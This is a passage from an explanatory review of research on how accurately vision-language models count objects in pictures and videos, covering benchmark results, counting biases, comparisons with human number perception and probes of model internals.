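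R80 is meant to show how far a model can count before it becomes unreliable. The researchers measured exact accuracy at each number of dots. Accuracy tends to fall as the number of dots grows, but it sometimes rises. For example, a model may miss a picture of five dots and then get every picture of six right. The researchers therefore fitted a curve that never rises. When accuracy rises from one number to the next, the fitting procedure replaces both values with their average, and it repeats this until no rises remain. R80 is the largest number of dots at which the curve is still at least 80%.

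Suppose a model sees four pictures for each number of dots. It gets all the pictures of four dots right, three of five dots, all of six and two of seven, so its accuracies are 100%, 75%, 100% and 50%. The fit smooths out the rise from five to six dots by averaging those two values, which gives 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 50%, so R80 is 6. If the model had missed one picture of six dots, there would be no rise to smooth out, and R80 would be 4.

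This sensitivity is one reason the intervals are so wide. Jia and colleagues calculated them by drawing a new random sample from the pictures at each number, with repeats allowed, and working out R80 again. They did this 1,000 times and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and both versions of Grok, were tested on only four pictures at each number in the main set. Grok 4.20 may therefore count much better than its R80 of 3 suggests, since its interval goes up to 20. It also got a larger share of the dot pictures right than Grok 4.5, whose R80 is 6.

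The two strongest Gemini models were still at or near 80% at 60 dots, the most in the main set, so the researchers made them another 30 pictures, six each with 80, 100, 120, 150 and 200 dots. With so few pictures at each number, and none between 150 and 200, the figure of 150 is rough. The gap between these two models and the other seven is still convincing, because their intervals start at 50 and 100, and only Claude Sonnet 5's interval reaches 50 among the rest.

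All nine models were close to perfect with up to four dots.

### The newest models

Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, publicly ranks models on counting and other visual tasks. In its *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), last updated in November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% at high reasoning effort, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3% at low effort. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two newest models, scored 90.1% at high effort and 88.3% at low effort.

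Each of these figures is the average of three runs. Fable 5.2's runs ranged from 91.9% to 94.6% and Gemini 4 Neon's from 91.9% to 93.2%, so the order of the top two means little. The difference in effort also makes the comparison less direct.

The rest of the ranking shows that AI models in 2026 vary widely in ability. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max scored 80.6% at high effort, Kimi K2.6 scored 56.8% at low effort, and an experimental vision version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 46.0%. The four lowest entries scored below 30%, and the weakest scored 14.4%.

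The questions resemble jobs a business might want done. In one, the model must count the workers standing or kneeling on a steel grid in a construction pit, and in another, the capsules left in a blister pack. In a third, it must find the right labeled bin and count the screws in it. The correct answers in the five examples Roboflow shows are 4, 6, 8, 22 and 22. A score of about 92% is therefore good evidence of accuracy on moderately full scenes like these, but not on scenes with a hundred objects.

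Roboflow has a commercial interest in comparing vision models, and many of the models it ranks are available through its website. Other tests of the newest models would therefore be useful, though the high scores fit the trend in the research papers.

### Which claims of failure still hold?

Every vision-language model that Jia and colleagues tested can count, at least to some extent. On photographs with up to ten objects, the strongest models miscount about one in ten, and weaker ones about a third. These error rates depend on the photographs, as CountQA shows, and a user who needs every count to be right still has to check them.

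Larger numbers are a different matter. Jia and colleagues also broke down their results on the FSC-147 photographs by the number of objects:

| Objects in the photograph | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 75% | 70% | 35–60% |
| 16–25 | 75% | 70% | 10–45% |
| 26–40 | 40% | 47.5% | 5–20% |
| 41–60 | 45% | 32.5% | 0–10% |
| 61–80 | 20% | 22.5% | 2.5–10% |

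The two best models become unreliable at around 25 objects, and the others at much lower counts. Each row covers only 20 photographs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 40 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful, but accuracy clearly declines as the number of objects grows. As of October 2026, it was fair to say that all nine models usually gave a wrong total for photographs with more than 60 objects.

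However, the size of the errors varies widely between models. With 61 to 80 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by 5.5 on average, less than a tenth of the true number. GPT-5 mini was off by 18.3 and Grok 4.5 by 23.8. Gemini 3.7 Flash would be accurate enough for many rough estimates, but the other two often would not.

Comparing tests from different years can also hide progress. Hou and colleagues found in December 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was exact on 51% of the FSC-147 photographs, and Jia and colleagues found in October 2026 that Gemini 3.7 Flash was exact on 52%. But Hou and colleagues stopped at 40 objects and used the best of three prompts, while Jia and colleagues went up to 80 and asked only for a number. On the photographs with 40 objects or fewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged about 62%. The two tests did not use the same photographs, so this is only a rough sign of improvement.

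The best models no longer fail in all dense scenes. Gemini 3.7 Flash could count 100 black dots on a white background but miscounted the objects in most photographs of 30 or 40, so the number of objects cannot be its only difficulty. The small Qwen models became unreliable after six or seven dots, even on a plain background.

None of these dense tests included Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or GPT-6.2. They may well do better, given how much Google's models improved on HoloCount's dense pictures between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three models' scores on Roboflow's questions don't show whether they can count dense pictures accurately, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also got 92% on photographs of up to ten objects and still miscounted four out of five with more than 60.

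## Which images make the models miscount?

A photograph of 30 objects differs from a white canvas with 100 dots in many ways. The photograph may show several kinds of objects, some objects may hide others, the background may have a pattern, and the model may have learned in training how many of the objects there usually are. Several research groups have tried to separate these possible causes of miscounting by drawing or editing pictures so that one thing changes at a time. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better on the same pictures.

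### Several kinds of object

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used very simple pictures. They showed outlines of triangles, squares and circles, all the same size, scattered on a white canvas without overlapping. Each picture had one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each, and the model had to give a total for each kind.

All eight models miscounted more often with three kinds of shape than with one. The best, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, got 60% of the totals right with one kind, 56% with two and 45% with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 58% to 54% to 30%, and GPT-4o from 44% to 39% to 23%. The researchers did not test people.

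Guo and colleagues found that models count less accurately when a picture has several kinds of shape than when it has one. They conclude that models count reliably with one kind and fail with several, but this is too strong. An accuracy of 60% is not reliable, although Qwen's answers were off by only 4% on average. Crowding may also cause some of the extra errors. Each kind of shape had its own number between 1 and 20, so pictures with three kinds held about 31 shapes on average, compared with about 10 for pictures with one. A test that kept the total the same and changed only the number of kinds would separate the two effects.

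### Hidden objects

People can often count things they can't see. If a black box covers part of a tray of cups, and the visible cups look like part of a 4 × 4 grid, most people will answer 16. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability in models. It uses 924 photographs of regular arrangements from FSC-147, each with a black box over part of it, and 1,250 simpler drawn pictures of 5 to 15 dots or squares. The instructions told the model to assume that the pattern continued behind the box.

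The researchers measured error by dividing the difference between the true number and the model's answer by the sum of the two. GPT-4o answered 21 for the 16 cups because it treated each row as having seven, so its error was 5/(16 + 21), or 13.5%.

Hiding some of the objects behind a box made every model count less accurately, but most of the error was present without the box. One model's average error on the photographs was 13.3% without the box and 14.8% with it. Across six models from 2024 and 2025, the box raised the average error from 22.0% to 27.6% on the photographs and from 11.9% to 15.6% on the drawings. Three undergraduates who looked at 100 covered pictures of each type had errors of 3.8% on the photographs and 0.9% on the drawings.

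Pothiraj and colleagues then gave three of the models a list of the objects' coordinates. GPT-4o's error on the covered photographs fell from 14.8% to 9.2% when the list included only the visible objects, and to 2.9% when it also included the hidden ones. So GPT-4o could count a list quite well, but it had trouble finding the visible objects in the picture and working out what was behind the box.

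CountGD, a purpose-built counter that counts only the objects it can detect, had an error of 10.3% on a smaller set of partly covered photographs, lower than that of any of the vision-language models. Ignoring the hidden objects gave more accurate counts than the models' attempts to include them.

### Familiar things with an unusual number of parts

A model can also miscount because it has learned what to expect. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing five models from 2025 slightly altered pictures of familiar things. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures.

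All five models correctly counted four legs in a picture of a puma. They still answered 4 after the researchers used an image generator to add a fifth leg, and all five said yes when asked whether this was an animal with four legs. The models did slightly better on an Adidas shoe with a fourth stripe, because o3 correctly answered 4 while the other four models answered 3.

The results for all the counting tasks, averaged over the five models, were as follows:

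| Altered picture | Correct number | Usual number |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% |
| Chess and xiangqi boards with a piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22% | 43% |

The paper reports 17% accuracy overall, but that average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. On the six counting tasks alone, accuracy was about 11%, and about 80% of answers were the usual number.

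Unlike the other pictures, the grids were the researchers' own invention, so the models could not have memorized them. The number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell, where the models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern. An expectation can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training. A blister pack with one tablet missing might cause the same mistake, though Vo and colleagues didn't test one.

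Seventy-eight people also counted the animals' legs. Those who saw each picture for two seconds got 94% of the altered animals right. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second got 50% right and gave the usual number about a third of the time. People also fall back on what they expect when they barely have time to look, but much less often than the models did.

Changing the instructions hardly helped. Asking the models to double-check each answer raised average accuracy across all the tasks from 17.05% to 19.75%, and telling them beforehand not to rely on prior knowledge added 1.87 points. On the animals, telling them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.8%. When the researchers showed the models the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs, the models correctly answered no only 12% of the time.

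A strong hint worked much better for GPT-4.1. The researchers showed it labeled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy on the animals rose from 10% to 61%. With the same hint, o4-mini gave the usual number 13% of the time, down from 97%, but was right only 8% of the time, so it had mostly stopped relying on the usual number but still could not count the legs. A user who knew enough to give this hint would probably not need the model's answer.

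Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests the surroundings help trigger the usual answer. GPT-5, tested later, scored 31%. Most of its improvement came from chess and xiangqi pieces, where it got 85% right, but it still got only 5% of the animals right.

### Color, texture and the wording of the question

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, started with black circles on a white background, up to 50 in a picture. They then changed the objects' color, shape or texture, or the background's color or texture, while leaving every object in the same place. They measured the average miss as a share of the true number. These are some of their results for four models from 2025:

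| Picture | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | InternVL3-9B | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green objects | 10% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Multicolored objects | 36% | 26% | 22% | 31% |
| Cross-hatched objects | 65% | 80% | 36% | 70% |
| Background of bubbles | 26% | 18% | 30% | 20% |

Changing one plain color to another made little difference, but some patterns, such as bubbles and cross-hatching, made the errors several times larger. The bubbles may have looked like more objects to count, and the cross-hatching may have made each object look like several small pieces. The error measure doesn't distinguish answers that are too high from those that are too low, so it can't confirm either explanation. Color also affects models differently. When Guo and colleagues gave their shapes random colors, GPT-4o became more accurate and Qwen2.5 72B became less accurate.

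Sengupta and colleagues also tried five versions of the question, from a general request to count the distinct objects to one that named their texture, color and shape. Naming the objects' color gives the model a way to tell them from the background. On textured backgrounds, it cut the 7B Qwen model's average error from 64% to 21% and Kimi-VL's from 45% to 10%.

More detail in the question had the opposite effect when the objects themselves had a texture. The 32B Qwen model gave the exact number 24% of the time with the general question, but 13% with the most detailed one. The researchers suggest that the extra details compete for the model's attention. But the detailed questions were also badly worded. One template, filled in for dotted objects, reads "Count the number of dots pattern with blue color objects", which a model could reasonably take as a request to count the dots.

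Sengupta and colleagues also tried changing the models' attention weights, which set how much each vector takes in from the others. They used a separate program to outline the objects, then doubled the weights on the visual tokens covering them and halved the weights on the background. Doing this in the late layers of Qwen3-VL-8B raised its exact accuracy from 33% to 35% on drawings with textured backgrounds, and from 22% to 26% on photographs from FSC-147. The same change made Kimi-VL slightly less accurate on both.

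These gains are small. Judging from the reported accuracies, the test seems to have used about 50 photographs, so the improvement from 22% to 26% would be only two more correct answers. The method also needs a program that can already outline the objects, and such a program could often count them directly.

### Counting across a video

In a video, a counter must also avoid counting an object again when the camera returns to it. *CountVideoBench* tests this with 2,600 computer-generated videos, each showing between 5 and 50 cubes or spheres of a single color. The objects stay still while the camera turns, and in 83% of the videos at least one object leaves the frame. Each of the 16 models received ten frames from each video.

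Among the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number most often, in 27.6% of its answers. GPT-5.4 was exact in 25.7% but came within 10% of the true number in 70.5%. Twenty people who saw the same ten frames from each of 104 of these videos, with no time limit, were exact 90.8% of the time.

The test has no matching set of still pictures, so these results do not show how much of the difficulty comes from video itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can count about 150 dots in a still picture, was right less than 20% of the time on videos with 18 or more objects. But the videos also show solid objects at an angle, and the researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut short the model's reasoning.

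The test has 100 videos for each number of objects it covers, so it is more informative about which answers the models favor. LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model, answered 20 for 716 of the 2,600 videos, and about 80% of its answers were 10, 12, 20, 30 or 50. It was right on 95% of the videos with 20 objects and on none of those with 21. It never answered 40, so it missed every video with 40 objects. It would have looked excellent at counting on a test that used only videos with 20 or 50 objects.

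The stronger models were less biased toward particular numbers. GPT-5.4 answered 39 at least 126 times more often than 37, 38, 40 or 41, and it tended not to answer 30. The people showed no such bias. Rewording the question changed how often three of the models were right, but none of them ever correctly counted 21, 22, 29, 31, 38, 39, 41 or 42 objects under any of the three wordings.

Some of these preferences may come from language. *RepProbe* (2026) tested how well models count repeated actions in videos. The number 10 made up 13.7% of the answers and 12 made up 7.6%. The models tended to give numbers whose names are common in ordinary text, but the correlation was moderate (0.41), so word frequency can explain only part of the pattern.

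### Noise and direction

Some counting errors behave like noise. If a model counts the same 24 eggs several times and answers 23, 25, 24 and 26, its misses partly cancel out. Other errors pull the answers toward a particular wrong number or make them consistently too low or too high.

The difference matters to anyone who hopes to improve a count by asking several times. Suppose the answers for one picture have an average signed error of b and a standard deviation of σ, and that each answer is independent of the others. The average of k answers then has an expected squared error of

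b² + σ²/k.

Asking the question more times shrinks only the second term. If σ is 2 and b is zero, the average of 16 answers is typically off by about 0.5. If b is −2, it is typically off by about 2.1, however precise the average looks.

*What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) reports that, averaged over many models, answers were too high when there were two or fewer items and too low when there were four or more. The models overcounted by 1.08 when there was nothing to count, by 0.74 when there was one item and by 0.49 when there were two. They undercounted by much more when the number of items was high. Some of the overcounting was unavoidable, because a wrong answer for zero items can only be too high. Adding a fixed amount to every answer would not correct the errors, because their direction changes with the number of items.

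A bias toward certain numbers, or toward the number an object usually has, is harder to detect with an average. A model biased toward 20 overcounts 19 objects and undercounts 21. A model biased toward a flag's usual number of stars answers too low when the picture has an extra star and too high when one is missing. Over a whole test, these errors can cancel out and leave an average signed error near zero. To find them, a researcher has to look at the answers for each true number separately, or compare the model's answers on altered pictures with its answers on the originals.

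Errors can also look random across a test but be consistent for each photograph. A model may always count one too many in one photograph and one too few in the next. Averaging repeated answers to the same photograph won't remove those errors either.

The twenty people who watched the videos made mistakes, but mostly different ones, and their most common answer was right for all 104 videos. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on their altered pictures. The models gave the same answer about 93% of the time and were right about 18% of the time. For 73% of the questions, none of the five answers was right, so no vote could have picked the correct number. Asking several different models would not have helped with the puma either, since all five models answered 4.

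## Do the models count the way people do?

Many vision-language models are nearly perfect with up to four objects and get worse with more. People show the same pattern when they have no time to count. Some researchers conclude that the models subitize, which means recognizing small numbers without counting. Others conclude that the models miscount because they can't attend to one object after another. But different processes can produce similar scores, so researchers need to test each claim separately.

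### Grading models like children

In *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) graded AI models by knower levels, which psychologists measure in children with the Give-N test. The models saw pictures of one to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art objects. To pass a number, a model had to answer with that number for at least 67% of the pictures showing that many objects, and less than half the time for other pictures.

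The earliest scores are now out of date. ViLT (2021) and BLIP-2 (2023) gave the right number less than 30% of the time and often repeated certain numbers, such as 4 and 6. They were one-knowers at most, a level typical of children under three.

*Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2025) is a later, larger version of the study with more models. LLaVA was a two-knower, while GPT-4V, Gemini Pro and Qwen2.5-VL were four-knowers. The researchers concluded that such models may subitize but cannot count. In one of its stranger replies, Gemini counted two things in a picture of a single apple, the apple and the white background.

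The preprint graded GPT-4V and Gemini as six-knowers, a level never seen in children. The published version no longer uses that label, possibly because it names no level above four. GPT-4V's accuracy was 74% in both versions, so the change probably came from the grading.

The grade also doesn't show how well a model handles larger numbers. The 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL was right on 89% of the pictures. Even if it made no mistakes with one to four objects, it must have been right on about 82% of the pictures with five to ten, far more than a four-knower child would get right.

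### Do the errors look like estimates?

To test whether the models estimate larger groups as people do, the published study compared each model's answers with those of a simulated person who makes no mistakes up to four and estimates larger groups with a Weber fraction of 0.15. The correlation was between 0.89 and 0.93 for the four-knowers, and 0.52 for BLIP-2. A program that counted perfectly would score only about 0.8, by a rough calculation, because the simulated person makes mistakes. Values near 0.9 therefore suggest that the four-knowers' wrong answers cluster around the right number, much as human estimates do.

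The preprint used a stricter test, which checked directly whether the spread of answers grew in proportion to their average. GPT-4V passed when counting people, butterflies and clip art, but not dots. Gemini didn't pass with any kind of object. When humans count, the kind of object makes little difference.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, tested a much wider range. They made 10,800 pictures, each showing 1 to 100 objects on a white background, and gave them to seven open models. The four stronger models chose the right number for 94.9% of the pictures with one to four objects, 85.6% of those with 5 to 20, and 52.2% of those with 20 to 100. All seven models tended to undercount in pictures with more than 50 objects.

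The models picked their answers from a list, so these percentages are not comparable with ordinary exact accuracy. The reported score for random guessing, about 8.3%, is consistent with a list of the 12 numbers used in the test. The four largest numbers were 29, 46, 74 and 100, so a model could miscount by several objects and still choose the right answer.

The larger numbers on the list are spaced by roughly constant ratios, which allows a comparison with people. An adult with a Weber fraction of 0.18 who estimated without bias and picked the nearest number on the list would be right about three quarters of the time, both for 5 to 20 objects and for 20 to 100. The models were right more often than this in the lower range and less often in the higher one. Their average error also rose from about 4% of the true number to about 17%, though under Weber's law it should stay about the same.

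Fu and colleagues also varied the objects' size and spacing, and removed texture, shape and color in turn. Accuracy depended far more on the model than on any of these changes, with overall accuracy ranging from 15.6% to 84.0% across models. But the three weakest models improved, from an average accuracy of 20% to 32%, when the objects were made smaller as their number grew so that their total area stayed the same. These models may have used the size of the objects as a clue to their number.

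In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) present another kind of evidence for humanlike estimation. They asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B whether a picture held a given number of objects, repeating the question for every number from 0 to 100. The model answered yes to a narrow range of numbers when a few umbrellas were in plain view, and to a wider, less stable range for harder scenes. Che and colleagues take this as confirmation that models subitize and estimate as people do. But any imprecise counter would accept more numbers for a crowd than for three umbrellas, whatever method it used.

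### Do models fail where people slow down?

People can usually count a larger group exactly by taking more time. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* that the models can't do this. They used people's reaction times to measure how much step-by-step work a picture requires, and predicted that models would fail most on the pictures that slowed people down.

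The researchers drew 3,200 pictures of one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapping by 60–80%, and either all one color or each a different color. People counted a fifth of the pictures and were told to be both quick and accurate. The four main models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers also tested the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

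| Picture | People | Four main models | Same models with chain of thought | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one color | 98.7% | 85.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Separate, different colors | 98.5% | 91.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Overlapping, one color | 69.9% | 43.9% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Overlapping, different colors | 71.8% | 61.7% | 61.1% | 72.1% |

As predicted, the models did worse as the number of shapes grew and when shapes overlapped, and both changes slowed people down. The correlation between human reaction time and model accuracy was −0.97.

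When overlapping shapes had different colors, the main models' accuracy rose from 43.9% to 61.7%, but people did not become significantly faster or more accurate. Budny and colleagues attribute the difference to language. A model can list the objects one by one as "the red shape, the blue shape," but if all the shapes are green and lie in a heap, no simple phrase picks out just one of them.

This is why they say the models lack *visually grounded* serial processing. The models work step by step when they write text, but they have trouble tying each step to a particular place in the image. Chain of thought helped with separate shapes but not with overlapping ones, which fits this account. The results for o3 with image tools such as cropping also fit it. On pictures of eight shapes, o3 was always right when the shapes were separate, but right only 10% of the time when they overlapped in one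 color. People got 73.5% of those overlapping pictures right.

Budny and colleagues found similar patterns in two tasks that don't involve counting. In one, people and models looked for the odd one out among six geometric figures, and model accuracy was lower for the kinds of figure that took people longer (a correlation of −0.73). In the other, both judged whether two rotated letters were the same or mirror images. As the angle grew, people took longer and the models made more mistakes. The main models averaged 56.7% on this task and people averaged 79.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

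### Interference between objects

A related theory explains why a system that takes in many objects at once would make mistakes. To see a red square beside a blue circle, a viewer has to solve the binding problem, which means registering that "red" belongs with "square". People who have to judge a scene too quickly sometimes combine features wrongly and report a blue square that isn't there. They avoid such errors by attending to one object at a time.

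*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the same errors. All four were perfect at finding a green circle among red ones, even with 50 objects. Their accuracy at finding a green L among red L's and green T's was about 90% with five objects and fell as more were added. People notice the first kind of target at once but have to search for the second.

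The researchers then asked the models to describe scenes of up to 15 objects, and counted the groups of three objects in each scene that could lead a model to combine features wrongly. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most such groups, so the number of objects alone did not explain the errors.

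In the counting task, the models counted one to five objects very accurately, but their accuracy dropped sharply from six. They did best when every object had its own color and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues argue that identical objects interfere with one another more because they draw on the same parts of the model's internal representation.

The two theories fit together, because serial attention is the remedy proposed in the binding account. They also share several authors, so their agreement is not independent support.

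Failures of binding, or matching features to the right objects, explain wrong descriptions better than wrong totals. To count identical black dots, a viewer has to tell them apart but doesn't need to know which color goes with which shape. Campbell and colleagues therefore stretch "binding" to include keeping similar objects apart when they explain counting.

Variety doesn't always help either. Sengupta and colleagues found much larger errors with multicolored objects than with green ones. In Che and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave the exact count for 76% of pictures of black dots but only 54% of pictures of multicolored polygons.

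The instructions may explain part of this conflict. Campbell and colleagues told the models to describe each object before giving the total, while Che and colleagues asked for only a number. Distinct colors would help a model that lists the objects in words but might add clutter for one that answers immediately. That would support Budny and colleagues' explanation, though nobody has tested it by changing only the instructions.

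### What reaction times can't show

A correlation with human reaction time shows that similar pictures are hard for models and people, but not why. When shapes of the same color overlap, they hide each other's edges, which would slow a person down and could also cause errors in a vision encoder that represents edges poorly. The model could then miscount even if it could go from object to object perfectly.

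The correlation of −0.97 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Judging from the reported significance level, it is based on eight points, one for each number of shapes. As the number of shapes increases, people's reaction times rise and model accuracy falls, and any two quantities that change steadily like this will be strongly correlated.

People slowed down on the overlapping pictures, but their accuracy still fell to about 70%. The reasoning models did as well as people on overlapping shapes of different colors. The remaining large difference was on overlapping shapes of a single color.

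The color result is harder to dismiss because it differs between models and people. But color may help a model detect shapes as well as describe them. A red shape on top of a blue one has a visible edge that a green shape on a green one may lack. Budny and colleagues reject this explanation because color didn't make people faster. That shows only that people could already see the edges well enough, and the models may still have had trouble detecting them.

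The reasoning models also differed from the four main models in more than their use of reasoning. They were separate and generally stronger systems, so better vision could account for some of their advantage.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, avoided that problem by training two versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on pictures with up to ten objects. One learned to state the total directly, and the other to give each object's coordinates first. On pictures with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy dropped to 0%, while the pointing version still counted well. This is good evidence that going from object to object helps a model count beyond the numbers it has practiced. It doesn't prove that the lack of such a routine causes every miscount, since a model with poor vision would point to the wrong places.

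### Newer models

The serial-processing hypothesis is based on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models don't share all of their limits. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 look for a red T among red L's and black T's. Both correctly reported whether it was present 98% of the time with 32 letters on the screen, while GPT-4o did no better than chance.

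Wick used the number of reasoning tokens as a rough equivalent of reaction time. When the target had a unique color, GPT-5.5's token count hardly changed as letters were added, but when the target shared its color with others, the count rose by about five tokens per letter. Human search times follow the same pattern.

GPT-5.5 was right 99.3% of the time when it counted one to four black T's among black L's. Its reasoning grew longer as T's and L's were added, to more than a thousand tokens on the most crowded pictures. People with enough time also put in more effort to stay accurate, as Trick and Pylyshyn's students did when they counted O's among Q's. In this respect, GPT-5.5 looks more like a person counting than a person glancing. Wick calls the result a departure from human counting, because people who find one target often miss the next, but Wick collected no human data on this task.

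Token counts are much less informative about Claude Opus 4.8. It used only three or four tokens to decide whether a T was hidden among L's, yet it was always right. It either searched without writing anything down or didn't need to search.

Other comparisons are mixed. People usually spend more extra time per item when the target is absent, because they have to check more of the display. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite with colored letters but followed the human pattern with black ones. The difference was more striking with pictures of short bars. People immediately notice a tilted bar among upright ones, but Claude Opus 4.8 reported one in about half of the pictures that had only upright bars.

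The two Gemini models with a counting range of about 150 dots are the strongest evidence against a general limit near four. No person could match that without counting. Jia and colleagues also found that GPT-5 mini's counting range fell from seven dots to two when they turned off its hidden reasoning. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that some of the model's apparent subitizing depended on working through the problem in text.

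### Which parallels survive?

The best-supported similarity between the models and people is that both do better with small numbers. The models' advantage appears across many models and kinds of picture, but "subitizing" may be the wrong name for it. People almost never miscount four clearly visible objects, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro miscounted in two of Jia and colleagues' ten photographs of four objects.

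Models and people could also share this small-number advantage without sharing a mechanism. Testolin and colleagues searched the captions in two large sets of training images and found that large numbers were much rarer than small ones. Cheyette and Piantadosi's theory of human number perception starts from a similar imbalance. Models and people may both be most precise with the numbers they encounter most often. Round numbers such as 20 and 30 also appeared in the captions more often than expected for their size, and some models overuse those numbers in their answers.

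Models and people also have trouble with many of the same pictures, particularly when objects overlap or resemble their surroundings. Human reaction time is therefore a useful warning sign of model errors, at least for models like those Budny and colleagues tested. It is less useful for explaining those errors, and the bars show that it can miss errors on pictures people find easy.

Weber's law describes the models only loosely. Their errors grow with the number of objects, but in Fu and colleagues' test they grew faster than the law predicts.

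The comparison with children is mostly an analogy. Children count neat rows more accurately than scattered objects, because rows help them keep their place. Jia and colleagues found the reverse when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered directly. It was right on 51% of neat arrangements, 58% of random ones and 67% of clustered ones. It did better on neat arrangements only when it marked each dot with a numbered tag. A child who practices this routine eventually learns it, but the model went back to its old way of answering as soon as the researchers removed the tags.

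## Where inside the model does the count go wrong?

A test score shows that a model miscounted ten tablets, but not why. Researchers who can download a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can look for the cause by recording the vectors it computes on the way to its answer. The weights of Gemini, Claude and GPT aren't public, so most of the evidence comes from open models, which count much worse than the best models.

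Pang and colleagues divide counting into three stages. The model has to register each object as a separate thing, form a sense of how many there are, and turn that magnitude into a number word. A model that fails at the first stage might merge two tablets or miss one. If it fails at the second, it has registered all ten tablets but has only a vague total or none. If it fails at the third, it has the right magnitude but writes "6".

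### What captions teach about number

CLIP was trained to match captions to images, which may teach an encoder little about number. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) gives two reasons.

One explanation is that captions rarely give exact numbers for larger groups. For more than about six objects, people tend to write "a group of" or "many". Researchers searched a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs for captions whose number word matched the number of objects counted by a detection program. They found more than 158,000 pictures for "two" but only about 100 for "ten". Many of the other numbers in captions were ages, dates or addresses.

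The other reason is the matching task. If only one picture in a batch shows dogs, the word "dogs" is enough to find its caption, and the word "three" adds nothing. An encoder can therefore do well at this task without encoding number.

The researchers therefore added a task that CLIP could not do without using the number. They took a picture of, say, three dogs, made a copy of its caption with "three" changed to "six", and trained CLIP to prefer the true caption. The penalty for one picture is

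−log [exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s′))],

where s is the similarity between the picture and the true caption, and s′ is its similarity to the false one. The penalty is small only when s is well above s′. Since the captions differ by one word, CLIP can reduce the penalty only by linking that word to the picture.

This raised CLIP's accuracy at choosing among nine captions on CountBench from 31.7% to 75.9%. Accuracy was 44.3% with the checked captions alone and 49.8% with the new task alone, so both changes mattered. A small replication, *CountCLIP* (2024), barely improved accuracy, from 27.5% to 28.9% at best. But it is weak evidence against the method because it used 2,000 counting pictures instead of about 200,000, and batches of five instead of 32,768.

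Captions can't fully explain why newer models miscount, because Qwen3-VL was trained on counting exercises and still gets counts wrong. CLIP's trouble choosing the right caption doesn't prove that its encoder loses information about the objects, because the vectors for individual patches may still encode where each object is.

### The case of 75 stones

To find out which stage fails, Pang and colleagues used their small Go model, which had learned to count up to 49 stones in pictures and up to 99 characters in text. The boards had 19 × 19 positions and also held white stones, so the model could not get the count by measuring how much of the board was covered.

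Each stone exactly filled one patch, which gave one vector for each of the 361 positions. The researchers trained a probe to look at a single vector and output 1 for a black stone and 0 for anything else. The probe learned only from boards with up to 49 stones. Adding up its outputs gives what they call the hidden number:

N_H = Σᵢ f(zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the vector for position i and f is the probe. They compared this with the true number, N_G, and the model's answer, N_P. The vision gap, |N_H − N_G|, measures how much goes wrong by the end of the encoder. The language gap, |N_H − N_P|, measures how much goes wrong after it.

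On a board with 75 stones, for example, the probe finds all 75, so the vision gap is zero. If the model answers 49, the language gap is 26. The vision gap stayed at about zero even for boards with 120 stones. The model's wrong answers on large boards clustered at 49, 5 and 6, and sometimes it gave no answer.

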